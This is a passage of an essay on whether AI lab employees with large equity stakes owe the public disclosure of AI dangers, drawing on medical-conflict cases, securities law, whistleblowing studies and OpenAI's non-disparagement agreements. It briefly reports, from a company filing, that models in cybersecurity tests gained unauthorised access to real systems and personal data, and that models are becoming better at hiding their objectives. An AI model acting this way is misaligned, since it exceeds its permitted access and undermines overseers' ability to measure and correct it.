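Lackey (2022), in *Epistemic Reparations and the Right to Be Known*, similarly observes that people cannot pursue legal reparations without knowing the relevant facts, and writes that the right to know "has the corresponding duty to tell". Lackey is discussing gross injustices that have already happened and places the duty mainly on states, so it doesn't transfer directly to a researcher. But the point that people need the facts to pursue their claims still applies. Private payment is enough when it leaves the victim with nothing more to claim and nothing to guard against. The danger from frontier AI would continue after Mara's donation, so the public would still have claims to pursue and a danger to guard against.

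Goodin's *Disgorging the fruits of historical wrongdoing* (2013) recommends giving up tainted gains partly because this requires less information than other ways of responding to a wrong. That helps when the wrongdoers are long dead, but it also means that someone could give up a fortune without anybody learning why it was tainted.

Coxon both gave up money and spoke publicly. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still has equity in OpenAI. If giving up the gain were all that anyone owed, his post would have been little more than a favour to the public. It seems more natural to say that he had the same reasons to speak as colleagues who stayed, and that those colleagues have a further reason if their shares are worth more because the public doesn't know what they know.

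### What she would have to disclose

Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Forlini complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. These are fair criticisms of a bare warning, and they suggest what a better one would contain. Hubinger's estimate was fairly precise, giving a probability, an outcome and a period, but readers still couldn't tell whether it assumed that the labs would keep racing, or what evidence supported it.

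Saunders ranks the grounds a lab might have for calling a system safe, and his ranking is a useful way to describe the evidence to people who can't examine it themselves. A mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it impossible for AI. Next comes a theory that allows precise calculation of the risk, as in nuclear physics, and then a safety case that most scientists accept and that testing supports. Extensive tests that tried and failed to bring out dangerous abilities are weaker evidence. The evidence is weaker still if the tests did find something dangerous, even if the developers understood the cause and fixed it. Where the risk is catastrophic, Saunders considers it unacceptable to patch only the behaviour that appeared in the test. Arguments that no outsider has checked rank lower, and "vibes", people's impression that the system is probably fine, rank last. A researcher who revealed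 that her lab had released a model after only patching a dangerous behaviour would tell the public more than she could by giving a percentage for the risk.

The public also needs to know what the lab plans to do. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to do so. A legislator who knows this can, for instance, ask the company what it will do if it is ready to build such a system before it has a plan. Saunders thinks labs should write down the conditions under which they would stop racing. Employees may know whether their lab has done this.

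Disagreements inside a lab matter too, because official statements tend to hide them. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, a researcher could correct the public impression by describing the range of opinion on her team without naming anyone. She should also include facts that suggest the danger is smaller. For example, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, which anyone judging his warning would want to know.

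### Who should hear it, and what she may keep back

If the aim is prevention, Mara should tell whoever can reduce the danger, which might be only a regulator or a committee of legislators. For instance, the EU's AI Act gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority when a company breaks the Act's rules. But a confidential complaint wouldn't inform the farmer who never uses AI. If he is entitled to judge the terms on which others endanger him, he needs at least an outline of what she knows. And if her shares are worth more because voters or investors don't know about the danger, she should tell them.

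Some technical detail should stay secret. If Mara has seen a model give useful help making a pathogen, she should report that but leave out the technical details. Saunders accepts that governments sometimes have to hide things from enemies, but he doesn't think the possibility of a leak always justifies secrecy. He wants anyone who cites that possibility to identify a specific threat, and he sets an extremely high bar for keeping a legislature uninformed.

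Labs also have ordinary commercial secrets. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy and copyright as potential obstacles to disclosure and suggests whistleblowing as one response. Mara has presumably promised to keep her employer's secrets, and that promise deserves respect when it protects product plans or customers' data. The promise has much less weight when it keeps a danger secret, because the people in danger never agreed to it, and a contract between two parties can't cancel what one of them owes to a third.

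How a company obtained a promise of silence also matters. Saunders writes that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who spoke out stood to lose vested equity worth millions of dollars. OpenAI took steps to undo this only after it became public. An employee who kept quiet to protect those shares would have been profiting directly from silence.

Many employees know little more about the danger than outsiders do. An accountant at a lab may have read no more about its safety tests than a journalist has. But if a lab withholds important information from its staff, that is itself worth reporting, and Saunders counts it as a warning sign. People with large stakes shouldn't avoid finding out about the danger, either. Goodin and Barry think beneficiaries should take reasonable steps to discover whether their gains came from a wrong. Crassus and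 Hortensius, two of the most influential men in Rome, accepted shares of a dead man's estate although they suspected that the will was forged. Cicero blames them, even though they had not forged it and did not feel guilty.

Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for staying silent than for not paying. Goodin and Barry suggest that someone who sees a 30% chance that his gain of $100,000 is tainted could give up $30,000. A disclosure can't be scaled down in this way, but a researcher who sees a 30% chance that a safety test was flawed can report the suspected flaw and give that estimate.

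The law can make this risky for her. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that some US whistleblower protections cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree widely about AI. It describes a proposal to protect people who reasonably believe that speaking out would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The same test would work well as a moral threshold. Under it, the accountant would usually owe the public nothing, but Mara, after four years of working on the models, might owe a lot.

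## What the law already requires of doctors and of companies selling shares

Whatever Mara owes the public morally, US law already requires some people with money at stake to disclose certain information. Doctors must tell patients about a personal interest that might affect their advice, and companies must describe the dangers of their business before they sell shares to the public. Courts and regulators have had to decide when these duties begin and whom they protect, and a duty for AI researchers would raise the same questions.

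### A doctor with shares in the research

The best-known medical case is the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in October 1976 with hairy-cell leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, told him he had reason to fear for his life and should have his spleen removed, and Moore signed a consent form. Before the operation Golde arranged for part of the spleen to go to a research unit, without telling Moore. Over the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle several times, thinking his health required it, and Golde took more blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, he was told they had none.

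By August 1979 Golde had grown a line of cells from Moore's blood, and the university later patented it. Golde became a paid consultant to the biotechnology company Genetics Institute and acquired rights to 75,000 of its shares. The company agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years, and the payments rose by $110,000 when the drug company Sandoz joined the deal. These facts come from Moore's complaint, which the court assumed to be true to decide whether he had a case.

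The court held that a doctor who asks a patient to consent to a procedure must disclose any personal interest, in research or in money, that is unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's judgment. Golde argued that using cells after their removal could not harm the patient. The court agreed in the case of a doctor who thinks of the research only after the operation. But a doctor who already has research plans might recommend surgery partly because of them, perhaps without realising it, and a reasonable patient would want to know that. Golde would have had this duty even if Moore needed the operation. The judges accepted that learning about a doctor's investments might distract a patient from his health, but thought the patient should decide what mattered.

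The court agreed that Golde had to disclose his interest, but it rejected Moore's claim that the cells were still his and that using them was conversion, the civil counterpart of theft. Golde therefore did not have to treat the profits as Moore's property. Golde's duty to disclose arose because he was asking a patient to rely on his judgment, not because he profited, though the profit was one of the things he had to mention.

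Shirley Quan, a researcher at the university, had no such duty. The patent named her as an inventor, she was due to share in any royalties, and she spent up to 70% of her time on the research. But she was not Moore's doctor and did not need his consent. The court left open whether she might be liable for helping Golde.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Unlike Golde, the organisers of the gene therapy trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died had mentioned the financial interests involved, but they did not disclose all of the risks. Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of a rare disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia, and he controlled it with diet and drugs. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania were testing whether a modified virus could safely carry a working gene into the liver, and they did not expect volunteers to benefit. Gelsinger received the highest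 dose on 13 September 1999 and died four days later of a severe immune reaction.

James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, had co-founded a company called Genovo with rights to market his discoveries. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of Genovo and the university held 3.2%, while Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. A university committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995. Its draft minutes included a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes did not. The committee let him keep his shares, without voting rights, and barred him from the company's scientific advisory board.

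When another company agreed to buy Genovo in 2000, Wilson was to receive stock then worth about $13.5 million. The stock later fell steeply, and he says he made much less. In *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010), the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson reports that internal university documents had implicitly valued his stake at $28.5 million to $33 million when the university approved the deal.

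Volunteers could read in one sentence of the consent form that Wilson, the university and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome. The sentence gave no amounts, but Steinbrook calls such a statement highly unusual for its time. The researchers did not tell volunteers that monkeys had died after higher doses of a similar virus, or that earlier participants had suffered serious side effects. An earlier version of the form had mentioned the monkeys' deaths. An AI lab employee who declared her shares but kept quiet about a failed safety test would make the same mistake.

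It is hard to know whether the money made any difference. Wilson said it played no role in any clinical decision, and Fretwell Wilson concedes that having a conflict of interest does not prove it affected anyone's judgment. The family sued and settled for an undisclosed sum. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital each paid the government a little over $500,000 to settle claims that they had made false statements about the research. Wilson accepted limits on his work with human subjects until 2010, and none of the three admitted the allegations.

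### How large a stake researchers must report

US medical researchers funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, must report a financial interest in a listed company if their shares and the past year's payments from it together exceed $5,000 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, gives the same figure for research contracts. In 2008 the threshold was $10,000, or 5% of the company. Shares in an unlisted company must be reported whatever their value, according to the University of Hawaii's guidance to its researchers, presumably because they have no public price.

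The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, has a higher disclosure threshold of $50,000 for investigators' shares in a listed company that sponsors a trial. It applies until a year after the study ends, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). The threshold for other payments from the sponsor is $25,000, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA financial disclosure threshold of $25,000 in payments to investigators*. In 2003, the University of Pennsylvania banned most such shareholdings.

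| Rule | Listed company | Unlisted company | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service funding | Over $5,000 in shares and payments | Any shares | Researcher reports to her institution |
| FDA approval | Over $50,000 in shares | Any shares | Sponsor reports to the FDA |
| University of Pennsylvania, 2003 | Over $10,000, or over 5% of the company | Any shares | Researcher may not take part without an exemption |

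At Anthropic's listing price, 61 shares would pass the $5,000 threshold. Mara's options are worth 2,000 times as much as that threshold.

Patients rarely see these reports. An institution that receives Public Health Service money decides whether a stake creates a conflict, and must answer public requests about its senior researchers' conflicts. The FDA gets its information from the trial's sponsor. If the person running the trial works for the sponsor, the sponsor only has to identify her as an employee, according to the University of Kentucky's *FDA Conflict of Interest Policies*. A similar rule for AI models would reveal that Mara worked for Anthropic, but not whether she held $10,000 or $10 million in shares. None of these rules covers a lab that trains models with its investors' money.

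### What a company must tell people who buy its shares

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business to investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which investors needed to hear what could go wrong with their money. Congress made registration compulsory in 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929.

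The prospectus must include the material risks of buying the shares. The US Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect, so an unlikely disaster can be material if its effect would be large enough. But a danger to the public is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, usually because it could cost the company money.

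The company signs the registration statement, along with its chief executive, its chief financial officer, its head of accounting and a majority of its directors. If the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact it should have included, people who bought the shares can sue. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, but a director can avoid liability by proving that she made a reasonable investigation. Buyers can recover roughly what they lost on the shares, up to the offering price. Ordinary researchers don't sign the statement, so buyers could not use this rule to sue Mara over a failed test missing from the prospectus. They could sue the signers, who depend on researchers like her to tell them about such tests.

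### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026. Its risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic's section is 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

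The best-known phrase in the filing, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", commits Anthropic to less than it seems to. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the whole sentence, in which Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. The sentence gives no probability, although Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

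Other passages are more specific. During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. One used a password it had found to get administrator access and reached someone's personal information. The company found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people build chemical or biological weapons. It expects that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

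These admissions are more useful to the public than the general warning, but the section's length is weak evidence of candour. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock listings, noted that companies commonly list many risks. They have good reason to, since investors find it harder to sue over a risk they had read about.

Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If someone used one of its models in an attack, the victims' lawyers could quote those statements to argue that the company had known of the danger. But investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out a material danger. Lawyers could also quote an employee's warnings in court, so a lab might want her to keep quiet even if it agreed with her.

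### The costs to everyone else

Chakravorti, dean of global business at the Fletcher School at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic considered how AI could hurt its shareholders but ignored how its products could harm other people. The filing covers catastrophes, job losses and rogue AI as risks to the company. For example, Anthropic warned that a serious accident at another lab could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that hurt its business.

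He proposes that the company also publish a Public Risk Statement. It would explain, for instance, who checks the work of AI systems and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule them. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks. Its examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker with the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. He thinks the statement would also benefit shareholders, who might eventually have to pay for such harms.

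Anthropic might fairly reply that it did not cause most of these harms. The Dutch case predates its first model, and the Kenyan workers were labelling text for OpenAI. A register of past harms also gives little evidence of the chance of a future catastrophe, so the new document would need forecasts that nobody knows how to make reliably. Anthropic can add that it has hidden very little about the dangers and that anyone can read a prospectus for free. Its founders told investors they started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". They expect those benefits to include cures for major diseases and much faster economic growth. The company also has safeguards against misuse, though it admits they are incomplete and that people have got around them.

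Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". Delaware law requires the company to report at least every two years on how it has served those interests. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts more than its results.

The Delaware duty is also weaker than it sounds. The company owes the statement to its stockholders and must publish it only if its charter says so. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the interests involved, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Mara could acquire that many by exercising a fifth of her options, for around $70,000. The farmer who never uses AI could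 not sue, although the directors are supposed to consider him.

Under Delaware law, a director's shares also do not by themselves create a conflict of interest when the board weighs profit against the public's interests. A director with $1 billion in Anthropic stock can therefore vote on how much danger the public should bear, while a medical researcher has to report a stake worth more than $5,000.

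### What AI laws make the labs publish

A company that never lists does not have to publish a prospectus. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC but had not decided when to go public. Companies may keep a draft private while the SEC reviews it and publish it shortly before they start marketing the shares. Anthropic announced its own confidential draft on 1 June and published its filing almost five months later, so the SEC could read about the risks months before the public could.

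Laws written for AI apply whether or not a company is listed on a stock exchange. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

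Developers send more sensitive information to California's emergency services office, including reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its listing. The EU's AI Act makes developers publish a summary of the data they trained a model on, but their safety documentation goes mainly to regulators. Neither law requires a company to reveal how much its staff would gain from a release, or an individual researcher to warn the public.

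### What triggers each duty

| Setting | Trigger | Who must hear | What they must hear | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Asking for consent | The patient | Risks of the treatment and the doctor's own interest | Patient can sue the doctor |
| Publicly funded medical researcher | A stake above the threshold | Her institution, which tells the funder | What she holds | Funder can suspend the grant |
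| Company selling shares | Offering them to the public | Possible buyers | Material risks to the investment | Buyers can sue the company and those who signed |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | Choosing that legal form | Shareholders | How it served the public benefit | Large shareholders can sue over the directors' decisions |
| Large AI developer in California | Revenue and the computing power used in training | The public, and the state for some matters | Safety framework and risk summaries | State can seek a penalty |

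Doctors and companies must describe the dangers because they are asking someone for consent or money. A doctor who owned no shares would still have to explain the risks of surgery. Personal gain creates a duty only for the medical researcher, who must declare her interest rather than disclose a risk. The AI developer's duty comes from building a powerful model.

### Whom a researcher resembles

Most people at a frontier lab have no patients, so they are closer to Quan than to Golde. The outside panel that reviewed the Pennsylvania trial made the same distinction in 2000. It advised against shareholdings in new therapies, even if the holdings had no practical effect, but distinguished them from investments in computer technology, which "involve no responsibility for patient care". The distinction was reasonable when most software could do nothing worse than lose someone's data, but it is harder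 to accept from a company that warns investors about biological weapons.

Patients and investors also need information because they can refuse. Moore could have gone to another doctor, and anyone who disliked Anthropic's risk section could have bought something else. The public can't opt out of the risk from a dangerous model, but US law gives people who live near chemical plants a right to information even though they can't veto the plant. In 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, Congress made companies that store large amounts of hazardous chemicals tell local officials what they hold. Any resident can ask to see the list and, like the villagers near the merchant's barn, act on what they learn. This law is the closest legal precedent for telling the public about AI risk, but the duty falls on whoever runs the plant, whether or not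 it makes money, and not on the chemists who work there.

Individuals sometimes owe strangers a warning. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even though the therapist has no relationship with the victim. Four years later, the same court found that a county had no duty to warn when it released a boy who had threatened to kill some unnamed child in his neighbourhood. There was no identifiable victim, and the judges doubted that a general warning would help. A danger to everyone on earth has no identifiable victim either, so by this reasoning Mara would owe the public no legal warning, even if she knew that a model was dangerous.

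Mara comes closest to a legal duty when she sells her shares. In 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur found rich ore in Ontario, and some of its staff bought shares before the company announced the find. A federal appeals court ruled in 1968 that anyone with material inside information must either disclose it to investors or not trade. Suppose that on the day Anthropic listed, Mara and Ines both knew about a failed safety test that the company had left out of its prospectus, and that the news would have sharply lowered the share price. Ines had no shares to sell, but Mara could have sold 10% of her stake that day for a profit of about $1 million. Doing so without disclosing the test would probably have been illegal.

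This rule resembles Cicero's principle against exploiting a neighbour's ignorance, but it protects only people who trade the shares. Mara could obey it by keeping her shares and saying nothing, even if their price stayed high because nobody outside the lab had heard about the test.

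## How a stake affects what researchers believe and say

Mara's stake could make her less likely to tell anyone about the failed safety test. She might persuade herself that the failure was unimportant. She might think it serious but keep quiet to protect the share price, or her employer might have made the shares depend on her silence. If she did speak, people might not believe someone with $10 million in the company. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from studies of auditors, students and corporate frauds, and it doesn't always apply well to AI labs.

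### What people come to believe

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran a series of experiments on legal disputes to study how people's interests shape their beliefs. They randomly assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant. Both sides read the same case materials, then predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading them. The plaintiffs tended to predict larger awards than the defendants did. Since both sides had the same information and chance decided their roles, the roles must have caused the difference.

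A stake can also bias professionals. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The gap is modest, but these auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned bias and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

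A second experiment tested whether people can set aside a role when they are paid to do so. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over an invented company. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. The agents also gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure. The sellers' agents still averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, so they seem to have believed their own side's case. The buyers' agents said their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

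The experimenters paid some agents a flat $9 and others according to the sale price. The method of payment made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations, and Moore and colleagues concluded that answering to a client biased the agents more than money did. They suggest that people who argue a case for money are less likely to end up believing it than people who argue it for other reasons, because they can attribute their arguments to the money.

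If the same is true at AI labs, Ines may misjudge her employer's safety work as badly as Mara does, even though Ines holds no shares. But the experiment is weak evidence that large stakes do no harm. Only 56 participants were agents, about 19 for each form of pay. They stood to gain a few dollars, and nobody has shown that $10 million would have as little effect.

The agents also overestimated their accuracy. In a third experiment, 57% of them bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the underlying process "moral seduction", because professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, thinks invested effort is a problem too, because people who have spent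 years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers.

It is harder to predict how a stake would affect a researcher's beliefs than a plaintiff's, because a plaintiff simply gains from a large award. An Anthropic shareholder has a reason to believe that the company's models are safe enough to release. She also has a reason to believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, which makes her shares look more valuable and the technology more frightening. Perhaps the most convenient belief is that AI is very dangerous in other companies' hands. Coxon described something like this to Axios, saying there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped people justify pushing ahead (Mills 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). So a stake could raise a researcher's estimate of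 the danger from AI in general while lowering her estimate of the danger from her own lab.

### Who stays quiet

Even a researcher with an accurate view of the danger may decide not to share it. The best evidence comes from corporate fraud, where the truth eventually came out and we can see who revealed it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Shareholders exposed only 3%, although their own money was at stake.

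More than a third of the employees who came forward kept their identity secret. Of those who gave their names, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Companies' shares fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation. The same fall from Anthropic's listing price would cost Mara about $2.1 million.

Money can also encourage people to speak up. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are much more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues tested two other explanations for this difference, that the rewards simply produced more baseless lawsuits and that healthcare staff spoke up because their industry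 is heavily regulated, and found support for neither.

The three rewards in the study's sample that had been settled averaged $46.7 million, slightly more than the average Anthropic employee's holding of $44 million at the listing price. The whistleblowers waited five to ten years for the money. A lab employee already holds the shares and would risk some of their value by revealing a serious problem, and the Act pays nothing for reporting a danger that doesn't involve defrauding the government. If a reward this large leads people to come forward, a similar sum in shares could plausibly keep them quiet. But the study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees knew something and never spoke.

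Share options may discourage employees from reporting misconduct. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined companies that faced shareholder lawsuits over their accounts, covering 784 cases at 663 companies from 1996 to 2011, according to Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal works. While they were misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees more options than other companies did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Among the companies that misreported, those with an employee whistleblower had granted options equal to 1.37% of their shares, compared with 2.44% at those without one, according to Posner (2016), a securities law blog post.

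Call and colleagues conclude that managers had an incentive to use options to discourage whistleblowing. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial". A company whose share price is soaring might hand out more options and also face more pressure to exaggerate its profits, without any plan to buy silence. The figures also describe whole companies, so they don't show that the employees who knew about the misreporting held the options.

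Anthropic's 1.8 billion staff options equal roughly 14% of its shares, based on the smaller of the two share counts in use at its listing. That is far above the figures in the study, but the comparison is of limited value because young technology companies usually pay this way. The high figure does not suggest that Anthropic wanted to keep anyone quiet.

Options may affect what employees do as well as what they report. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when companies increased ordinary employees' options, they also did more to manage their reported profits, more through real business decisions than through accounting entries. The link was weaker at companies that were monitored more closely. An AI lab could have a similar problem if staff with options were quicker to accept a rushed safety test. They would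 have no need to hide it, because nobody would think of it as misconduct.

More recent work suggests that the timing of the money matters. In a draft called *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 people whether they would report a fraud, varying whether their stock options would vest soon or much later and whether the options were currently worth anything. Participants with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones when the options would vest soon, but less willing when the wait was long. The draft also cites a 2018 experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman, in which people with stock they could sell freely were less likely to report than people with restricted stock.

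If the results carry over to AI, the employees most likely to keep quiet would be recent hires at a successful lab, whose options are valuable but will take years to vest. Mara's options have already vested, which puts her closer to the group most willing to speak. That group's willingness is partly self-interested, though. Half of the participants who held options said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, and the draft suggests that some of them meant to sell before reporting it. The participants were also responding to an imaginary fraud, and people whose real jobs are at risk may be much less willing to speak.

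### When silence was a condition of keeping the shares

For several years, OpenAI used contracts to tie departing employees' shares to not criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there on governance and safety for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign such an agreement. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he expected to forfeit vested equity as a result, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI but wrote, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet though."

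Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. The ban on criticism was permanent, and employees who signed could not mention that the agreement existed, so outsiders knew nothing about the terms until Kokotajlo refused to sign. More than 500 people may have signed, although many may have had no criticism to make.

The day after Vox's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never done so, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his. It also promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and to release people who had signed it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the company could take shares back. Vox reported documents showing that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the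 terms.

The threat didn't work on everyone. Saunders had planned to leave fairly quietly, to avoid causing problems for colleagues who thought it worth staying, but the agreement destroyed his trust in the company. He also saw that it could disable OpenAI's internal checks, because the company could fire a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then use the member's shares to stop them from discussing the dispute with the public or the government.

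In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. They add that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers are not yet regulated.

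The signatories asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks, and not to threaten "any vested economic benefit" in response. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. In return, they accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and that employees should normally try an adequate internal process first.

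Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory working at a frontier lab who gave his name. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. This fits the idea that people with jobs and shares to lose keep quiet, but it doesn't separate the effect of the shares from that of the jobs, because an employee without equity would also have had reason to stay anonymous.

### What the labs' terms say now

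The threat to vested shares has largely gone, at least on paper. Anthropic also removed such clauses from its standard severance agreements in 2024 and said it would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, scored whether their agreements allow staff to report safety problems. AIWI reports that Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI zero, because neither had published any such protection. By then, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies, but AIWI thinks its protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

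Labs still have other financial leverage over their staff, such as unvested shares. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's staff had to stay six months before any of their stock vested. Confidentiality agreements signed at the start of a job also remain in force after it ends. Kokotajlo was still bound by his after he refused to sign anything else.

*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Some of the information reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, but the company did not identify the information or the recipient. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, cautioned against assuming that the law protected the researchers. California's existing protections cover reports to the government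 or within the company, and he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private groups.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI adds some protection for lab employees, who need only reasonably believe there is a danger. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by making restrictive agreements unenforceable and offering double back pay to people who suffer retaliation. Double back pay would matter a great deal to Ines, but less to a researcher whose unvested shares are worth many times their salary, unless a court counted the shares as pay.

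### Whether anyone believes a shareholder

If Mara speaks anyway, listeners can find a reason to dismiss whatever she says. They can put it down to self-interest if she says the models are safe, and call it hype to raise the share price if she says they might kill everyone. Axios reported that critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of this kind of hype.

A listener can better judge an insider's warning by asking how likely she would be to give it if she didn't believe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is an even chance that an insider is seriously worried, and that 20% of worried insiders say so in public. Insiders who are not worried sometimes issue warnings too, and those with shares do so more often because a warning may raise the share price.

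| Insider | Warns if worried | Warns if not worried | Listener's belief that she is worried, after a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has shares | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |
| Has no shares | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

A shareholder's warning is still evidence in this example, but much weaker evidence than the same warning from Ines. If shares also keep some of the worried people quiet, so that only 12% of them speak, a shareholder's warning raises the listener's belief to just 55%. The listener learns very little from silence in either case, since most insiders stay silent whether or not they are worried.

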